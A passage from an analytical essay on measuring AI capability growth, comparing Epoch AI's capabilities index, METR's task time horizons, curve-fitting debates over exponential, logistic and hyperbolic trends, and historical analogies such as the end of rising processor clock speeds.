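| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
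| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 | 141.8 |

The Claude scores rose by 10 points on Anthropic's index and by nearly 12 on the public one, with no change in loss. On the public index, o1 also scores clearly higher than GPT-4.5, with a 90% range of 140.9 to 143.7 against 134.9 to 139.4. The pattern therefore isn't due only to Anthropic's choice of tests, although the two indices use the same method and are not fully independent.

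Kaplan used these figures to argue that developers should not base limits on AI development on loss alone. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model, and could push developers towards still more reinforcement learning.

Reasoning models from other companies show smaller gains. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8 on the public index, and the ordinary one scored 139.0. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, built on its V3 model, scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3 less than four weeks earlier. These gains of 6 to 7 points are about half of o1's lead over GPT-4o, perhaps because the ordinary versions had already benefited from some reinforcement learning.

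None of these comparisons separates the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. OpenAI's "Pro" models use more computation on each question than the standard versions, so comparing the two is a partial check. On the public index, o3-pro scored 0.5 points above o3, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above GPT-5.5. Both differences are within the margin of error. Once a model has learned to reason at length, extra computation per answer seems to add much less than learning to reason did.

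The index may also favour reasoning models. Mathematics and programming are easy to check automatically, so they suit both benchmarks and reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on short factual questions, and an index with more such questions would probably narrow the gap between GPT-4.5 and o1.

### How the index combines different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index to compare models that had not taken the same tests. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. They then assume that

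score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together, choosing those that brought the predicted scores closest to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. The formula contains no dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability they found was not built into it.

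They set the zero of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, and gave that test a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, a difference of 1.05. The formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 would score 93%. Two more models, each better than the last by 1.05, would score 98% and 99%. Equal steps in capability would therefore raise the test score by 10 percentage points, then 4, then less than 2.

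Epoch AI scaled the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A given difference between scores is supposed to mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI found that, at the index's launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear growth on the index can therefore describe the same progress as exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete.

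The method's main simplification is treating capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Even so, the single-number formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

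### Tests that ran out of room

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and some recent ones lasted barely a year. OpenAI's scores on high-school competition problems, for example, rose from under 10% with GPT-4o to nearly 90% with o3-mini in less than nine months.

Models improved on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, much faster than estimates of its difficulty had suggested. Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including Tier 4, were still well beyond the best models, but warned that these estimates were probably too high because few models had scored well enough to measure the difficulty precisely. The best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI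 had declared the test saturated.

A score can also stop rising well below 100%, even if models keep improving, because the test is faulty. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

Once several models score near the top of a test, small improvements can't be distinguished from large ones, which can hide either a speed-up or a slowdown in progress. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, described this problem in METR's tests, which had too few difficult tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was double that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and Lee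 concluded that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI's public index combines easy and hard tests, so it can track progress after individual benchmarks saturate. These are some of the models that set a record on it.

| Released | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
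| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, which is less than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score. It then rose by 12.7 points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

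The earlier rate is the less certain of the two. GPT-4 and its immediate successors contributed almost nothing to it, so it depends mostly on the rise up to GPT-4, and Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The date of the change is also approximate, because a fit that joins two straight lines may put the bend too early when the data contain a sudden jump, such as the one to o1-mini. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons and dated it to October 2024, just after that jump. The date matters because if the acceleration had begun by April 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models can't have caused it, since they were released five months later.

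Two other analyses by Epoch AI support the link with reasoning models. In one, it fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. In the other, it found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among other models.

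The rise may have become even steeper. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, probably in large part because AI now speeds up the research. Some of that progress comes from unreleased models. According to 机器之心, one from November 2026 scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the in-house index. Later public scores may not be exactly comparable with the table, because the index's statistical method changed on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

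### One curve or two?

Predictions in 2023 that models would keep improving about as fast as before were right, at least on this index. Many people based them on the expectation that developers would keep training larger models on more text, which does not explain most of the gains of 2024 and 2025. Even o3-mini outscored GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model up to then, by 141.5 to 137.6. Aschenbrenner's version of the argument did better than one based on size alone because he counted giving models more time to think as a separate source of improvement.

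One description of the gains after GPT-4 is that the overall trend continued and developers changed the methods they used to sustain it. Another is that pretraining followed an S-curve that levelled off after GPT-4, and reinforcement learning then began a second one. Both descriptions can fit the same chart, because several S-curves can add up to a nearly straight line.

Suppose each new method eventually adds 20 points, about three-quarters of them within two years, and a new method arrives every two years. Total growth then stays between about 8.6 and 11.4 points a year, even though the gains from each method run out. If no new method follows the last one, growth falls from nearly 11 points a year to less than 1 within two years. An investor who expects successive S-curves therefore needs to know whether another method is coming.

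OpenAI's flat stretch looks more like a pause at one company than a sign that pretraining had finished its S-curve. Its models' loss fell steeply again in 2026, and Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI had problems with pretraining that it has since fixed, and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from scaling up pretraining in the meantime.

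The steady gain of 6 points a year among non-reasoning models came from better training after pretraining as well as from pretraining itself. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts as a non-reasoning model, scored 3 to 4 points higher than its predecessor with no change in loss.

If pretraining and reinforcement learning contribute separately, OpenAI's scores should have risen faster once its loss began to fall again, and they did rise slightly faster. Its score on the public index rose 9.6 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.2, when loss was almost flat, and 13.5 points a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, as loss fell. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so the difference could be due to chance.

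The gains available from reinforcement learning depend on what it does to a model. Pachocki describes pretraining as creating a model's abilities and reinforcement learning as bringing them out. If he is right, the argument from size was incomplete but not wrong, since scale supplied the abilities that later training made usable. More reinforcement learning on the same base model should then bring smaller and smaller gains until a better base model replaces it.

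The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks companies are instead building in skills one at a time. He points to the many firms selling practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, and reasons that a model that learned as people do wouldn't need to rehearse every program it might use. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares how companies pay experts billions of dollars for questions and worked answers to how programmers once built expert systems by writing down specialists' knowledge as rules. On this view, gains should stay close to the tasks used in training, and benchmarks that resemble those tasks will overstate models' overall progress.

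Dwarkesh acknowledges a good counterargument, which is that teaching a common skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. Companies might therefore buy these environments even if their models generalised well. Results from ordinary work are better evidence for his view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied. We would expect this gap if training on automatically checkable tasks transferred only partly to real work, which is messier. We would also expect it if the models' abilities were general but the work depended on information or cooperation they lacked.

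A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A company would take base models from several years, give each the same reinforcement learning, and test them all on tasks unlike those in the training. It would also give one base model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If newer base models scored much higher after identical training, pretraining would still be driving progress. If they scored about the same, while the single base model kept improving with more reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning would be driving progress instead. If the gains disappeared on unfamiliar tasks, Dwarkesh would be right that the companies had paid for narrow skills.

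In Kaplan's comparison, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, and o3 scored another 6.5 points above o1. The second gain is less than half the first. If OpenAI had increased reinforcement learning by the same factor each time, this would suggest that gains from reinforcement learning were already levelling off. But OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for reinforcement learning in either model, so outsiders can't tell whether the smaller gain came from diminishing returns or from a smaller increase in training.

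## Can the data show whether a curve is exponential or about to bend?

Two gains at OpenAI, from GPT-4o to o1 and from o1 to o3, are too few to show whether reinforcement learning was levelling off. METR's time horizons form a longer series, running from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2026. Analysts have fitted an exponential, an S-curve and a curve that shoots up to infinity to versions of this series, and each produced a convincing chart. An exponential and an S-curve are hard to tell apart at first because the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential.

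### The early part of an S-curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the quantity being measured, t is time, K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. The inflection point comes at t₀, when y has reached half of K. Long before then, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that adding 1 to it hardly matters, and the curve nearly matches this exponential:

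x = K · e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing the first formula by the second gives y/x = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))). Subtracting that from 1 gives the shortfall, the fraction by which the logistic curve lies below the exponential. The shortfall always equals y/K, the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic curve has already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, for example, the logistic curve is 5% below the exponential.

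Suppose that time horizons are heading for a ceiling of 100 hours and that they doubled every four months at the start.

| Share of ceiling reached | S-curve | Exponential | Shortfall | Time to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 1.01 hours | 1% | 27 months |
| 5% | 5 hours | 5.3 hours | 5% | 17 months |
| 10% | 10 hours | 11 hours | 10% | 13 months |
| 25% | 25 hours | 33 hours | 25% | 6 months |
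| 50% | 50 hours | 100 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 90 hours | 900 hours | 90% | 13 months ago |

Finding this ceiling while the horizon was still 5 hours would require detecting a gap of 15 minutes. Even if analysts knew the early exponential perfectly, a 5% error in the latest measurement would change the estimated ceiling to 49 hours if they measured 4.75 hours, or to 2,100 hours if they measured 5.25. In practice, they have to fit the exponential to the same points, some of which already reflect slightly slower growth, so the fitted curve lies closer to the data and the gap looks even smaller.

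AI measurements have errors far larger than 5%. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an upper limit of 66 hours, or 5.5 times the estimate. A single measurement that uncertain could not rule out the exponential until the S-curve had reached 82% of its ceiling, almost nine months after the inflection point in this example. Measurements of several successive models would reveal the bend sooner.

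The growth rate is a slightly better guide than the level. On a logistic curve, it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so at 25% of the ceiling the doubling time has lengthened from 4 months to 5.3. If an analyst could show that the growth rate had fallen by less than a quarter, the inflection point would have to be at least six months away. Knowing this would be much more useful to someone renting servers than to someone building a data centre.

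### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to describe what AI systems can do in terms of human work. The original 170 tasks came from three collections. One has 66 small steps in software work, another covers software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and the third has research-engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. It then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

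For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. The two fitted numbers are h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one model on tasks of different lengths and doesn't show whether progress over the years is levelling off.

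The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h · (1/4)^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These imply that β is about 0.8, in which case GPT-5 would complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore fail about half of two-hour tasks but still complete some longer ones.

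| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 appear in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Those from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. The last value comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates with new results. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because including them would have required changing the software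 through which models use tools, so the long series combines old and new measurements. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by as much as a quarter. The values from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 predate that correction.

### How fast is the horizon doubling?

METR's answer in January 2026 depended on where the series started. The right-hand column below shows each rate extended from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

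| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one work-month |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

An exponential should have the same doubling time in every window. Here growth is faster in the later windows, whereas an approaching ceiling would slow it. The later windows also contain fewer models. METR's 2025 paper had suggested that the pace picked up in 2024, but it was based on six data points. After the update, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, which multiplies the horizon by roughly ten each year, compared with 3.3 for seven-month doublings. Its author warned that the change could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, and one of the three trend lines he drew returns to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

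The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time. Epoch AI's figure of a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a doubling about every six months, fits GPT-5's score on the original tasks. On the newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, which gives a doubling time of just under five months. Both calculations use the same models and release dates.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then individual tasks, then attempts, and fitting the curve again each time. It treats the human times as exact, although some are based on few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that no person completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes that uncertainty throughout the calculation, which widens the intervals by 14%. If METR's timed workers were consistently faster or slower than typical ones, by as much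 as people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally does not change their growth rate.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than an average expert's, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. If the measured times for the longest tasks were instead too long, growth would look faster than it is.

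### Not enough long tasks

The original tasks took people between two seconds and eight hours. That range suited models with horizons of minutes. But a model with a 12-hour horizon completes most of the longest tasks, so METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond them to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A simplified example shows how much an estimated horizon can depend on a single task. If a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks and its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, completing six implies a horizon of 13 hours, seven implies 23, eight implies 44, and nine implies 119. One extra success can nearly triple the estimate. METR uses many more tasks, of varying lengths, but the newest models' horizons depend mostly on the few that they sometimes fail. METR describes any value above 16 hours as unreliable on these tasks, so the entry for Claude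 Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

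This is the best recent evidence against a bend in 2026, at least for tasks that a program can check. But METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people, so the upper end of the chart, where a bend would show first, depends most on estimates.

### An S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours

The strongest published case for a bend is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026). Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve, by release date, to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also tried an S-curve, but had placed the inflection far in the future.

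Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of these numbers suggests, the typical miss is about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. This gap doesn't settle which curve is better, because the two were fitted to minimise different errors. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizons themselves, so the most recent models have the most influence on the fit. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds 144 to the total squared error, while overstating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 adds only 11.

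A curve fitted this way can be very wrong about the early years and still score better, and the S-curve also has one more adjustable number than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that both facts made the comparison unfair. They added that, like METR, they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

METR's own statistic is also weaker evidence than it looks. Its exponential curve explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but horizons had grown several thousandfold since GPT-2. Over a range that wide, a curve that had begun to flatten in the last year would also fit very well.

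Later models allow a fairer test. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so if the curve bends in early June 2025, its ceiling is twice the time horizon at that date. On the original tasks, o3 had reached 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes in July. Interpolating between them gives roughly 100 minutes for early June, and so a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

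GPT-5's horizon was 56% longer on METR's newer tasks, so the S-curve's ceiling should rise in proportion, to a little over five hours. Opus 4.5 had already matched that ceiling in November 2025. Opus 4.6 more than doubled it in the month the paper appeared, although the lower end of its interval was five hours, just under the ceiling. The simple S-curve proved wrong within about two months, when Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, three times the ceiling.

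Ge and colleagues had a second model, which has lasted longer. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The reasoning curve applies only to models trained to reason, and it keeps the product rising after the base curve levels off. A product of equally spaced S-curves provably grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then at a steadily falling rate, and stops growing after the last one. In the fit to METR's data, the base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

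By July 2026 METR's older tasks could no longer measure the best models, so only the November update bears on the prediction. In that update, METR reported continued exponential growth on checkable tasks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses also fell during 2026, which is evidence against the claim that the base curve passed its inflection point in 2024. Ge and colleagues could reply that they had always said new breakthroughs would keep the exponential going. That is reasonable, but no measurement can contradict the theory if every continued rise counts as a breakthrough.

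They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that the forecasts were fragile, since the data up to November 2025 were compatible with both shapes. The version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, changed the title from a question to a denial, though by then the evidence supported a denial even less.

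### A curve that reaches infinity

The same mistake in curve fitting had already produced the opposite conclusion. After METR published GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, one blogger proposed that horizons were growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola:

H = C / (t_s − t)^q

H is the horizon, C is a constant, and q sets how abruptly the curve rises. The horizon becomes infinite at the date t_s, which would mean AI systems could do tasks of any length. When q is 1, the horizon doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 16 months left before t_s, the first doubling takes eight months, the next four, then two, then one.

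The idea has some justification. If AI systems could one day do any task that people can, however long, their horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity in finite time. The blogger found that the hyperbola fitted METR's data much better than an exponential did. The fitted curve reaches infinity at a date between autumn 2025 and November 2026, depending on q.

Another blogger checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the horizons. Fitting the exponential to the horizons as well cut its error from 1.29 to 0.11, making it a better fit than the hyperbola with q set to 2. The exponential was also the better fit when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The first blogger agreed and corrected the post.

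The earliest of these dates passed in late 2025, when the best horizon was about five hours, and the latest passed in mid-November 2026. METR's update a few days later still included plenty that models could not do, which rules out these particular hyperbolas. A gentler form of faster-than-exponential growth, such as a doubling time that shortens by a few percent with each doubling, would be as hard to detect as an S-curve far below its ceiling. The blogger who found the error also fitted a curve of that kind and an S-curve. By eye, both matched the data as well as the exponential did, but their forecasts were very different.

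### Choosing the vertical axis

All these disputes are about progress measured in hours of human work. The same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in roughly a straight line. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 5 points, so growth of 15 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. The earlier rate of 8 points a year implies a doubling about every seven and a half months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

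Neither unit is obviously the right one. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all progress from the first language model to Opus 4.5, and few users would agree with that. The index avoids that result, but its units depend on an assumption too. Its formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%, on every test with the same slope. A different assumed curve would fit many of the scores about as well but stretch some parts of the scale relative to others.

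The inflection point also depends on the axis. A logistic curve plotted in hours or minutes has one at half its ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, which the index in effect uses, the curve has no inflection point because its growth rate falls from the beginning. Ge and colleagues' date of June 2025 therefore described a curve in minutes and could not show whether AI capability in some deeper sense had started to slow. If models stopped improving altogether, however, the line would go flat on both scales.

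Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how steadily tasks get harder for AI as the time they take humans increases. He used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and did not assume the shape of the relation in advance. The relation was close to a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

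Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached an hour in early 2025. This may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but it can't explain the growth over the following year, when the horizon went from 1 hour to about 12, doubling roughly every three months. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, the doubling time would have been five months, still shorter than the original seven.

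Agreement between the index and the horizons is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but notes that they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have put the most effort into training. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. If models began improving faster mainly on work that computers can mark, both charts would bend upwards even if progress on other work did not speed up as much.

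The straight line may be steepening at Anthropic, where METR estimates a speed-up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the points well. That reading implies slower growth from here than a lasting speed-up of 1.9 would, because a one-off jump would not recur. The change is smaller for OpenAI's models, which have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the best models since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

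### Horizons on real work

Measuring success in real jobs would avoid some of these problems. Naam argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks, because a program has to grade them, and that AI systems do much worse on the messier work inside OpenAI and Google. Software maintainers, for instance, rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart, though both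 horizons are far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for Claude Mythos Preview.

By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the largest relative gains came on the longer tasks. So someone who can check the work and discard half of it would see rapid exponential growth in the same four percentages, while someone who needs the work to be right four times out of five would see very little growth. The calculation is rough, since it uses only two ranges and the 80% figures extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either range. But the result agrees with the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon.

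OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. If they kept moving on to harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress, and the horizon could look flat while the models were still improving.

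## What happened to earlier technologies that grew exponentially?

Seven years of data on time horizons are too few to show how the growth of language models will end. Several older technologies grew exponentially for much longer, and their records include either the slowdown or a series of predicted slowdowns that never came. Five examples are processor chips, internet traffic, solar panels, DNA sequencing and airliner speed. These cases can help us find out what stopped or prolonged each trend, and whether anyone could have known beforehand. They are less useful for estimating how often trends last, because they aren't a random sample. People remember the trends that lasted longest or ended worst.

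### Clock speeds stalled while transistor counts kept doubling

In November 1971 Intel introduced the 4004, the first complete processor on a single chip. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, lists it with 2,300 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and a clock speed (the number of steps a chip performs each second) of up to 740 kHz. By October 2004 Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.6 GHz, nearly 5,000 times the 4004's clock speed, so clock speeds had doubled about every 2.7 years for 33 years.

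The number of transistors grew faster still. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, about 35 million times as many as the 4004, which is a doubling every two years for half a century. Part of that growth came from larger chips. The H100 has almost 70 times the area of the 4004, so transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) adds that transistors have shrunk more slowly since about 2014, and that the sizes manufacturers advertise no longer match any structure on the chip.

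The chip industry expected clock speeds to keep rising too. In 2001 its shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, projected speeds of 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016, according to slides by Kahng. This was cautious by past standards, since it meant speeds would double only every four and a half years between those dates. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* combines recorded speeds up to 1999 with the roadmap's projections up to 2016, and its source note describes both as data.

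In October 2004, Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* relayed reports that Intel had abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium. Soon afterwards, Intel promised "Adding value beyond GHz" in a presentation, and AnandTech asked what had happened to the expected 10 GHz processors. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

The cause was heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is proportional to

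N · C · V² · f

The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to NCV²f, where N is the number of transistors, C is the electrical charge each one stores per volt, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage in the same proportion. If both fall by 30%, C falls by 30%, V² falls by about half and the clock can run about 40% faster. Each transistor then uses about half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter. This is called Dennard scaling, and it depends on lowering the voltage along with the dimensions.

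| Change per generation | Voltage falls by 30% | Voltage stuck, clock 40% faster | Voltage stuck, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors in the same area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

The Shape of Code reports that engineers had difficulty lowering chip voltage below about 1 volt. With the voltage stuck, three more generations of rising clock speeds would have turned a 100-watt chip into an 800-watt one. The Shape of Code also reports that the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked a significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Some layers were already down to five or six atoms, and current escaped as heat even when the transistors were off, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times story.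 Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said that "classical scaling is dead". In 2007 manufacturers redesigned the insulating layer with materials such as hafnium oxide, which let transistors keep shrinking but did not restart the rise in clock speed.

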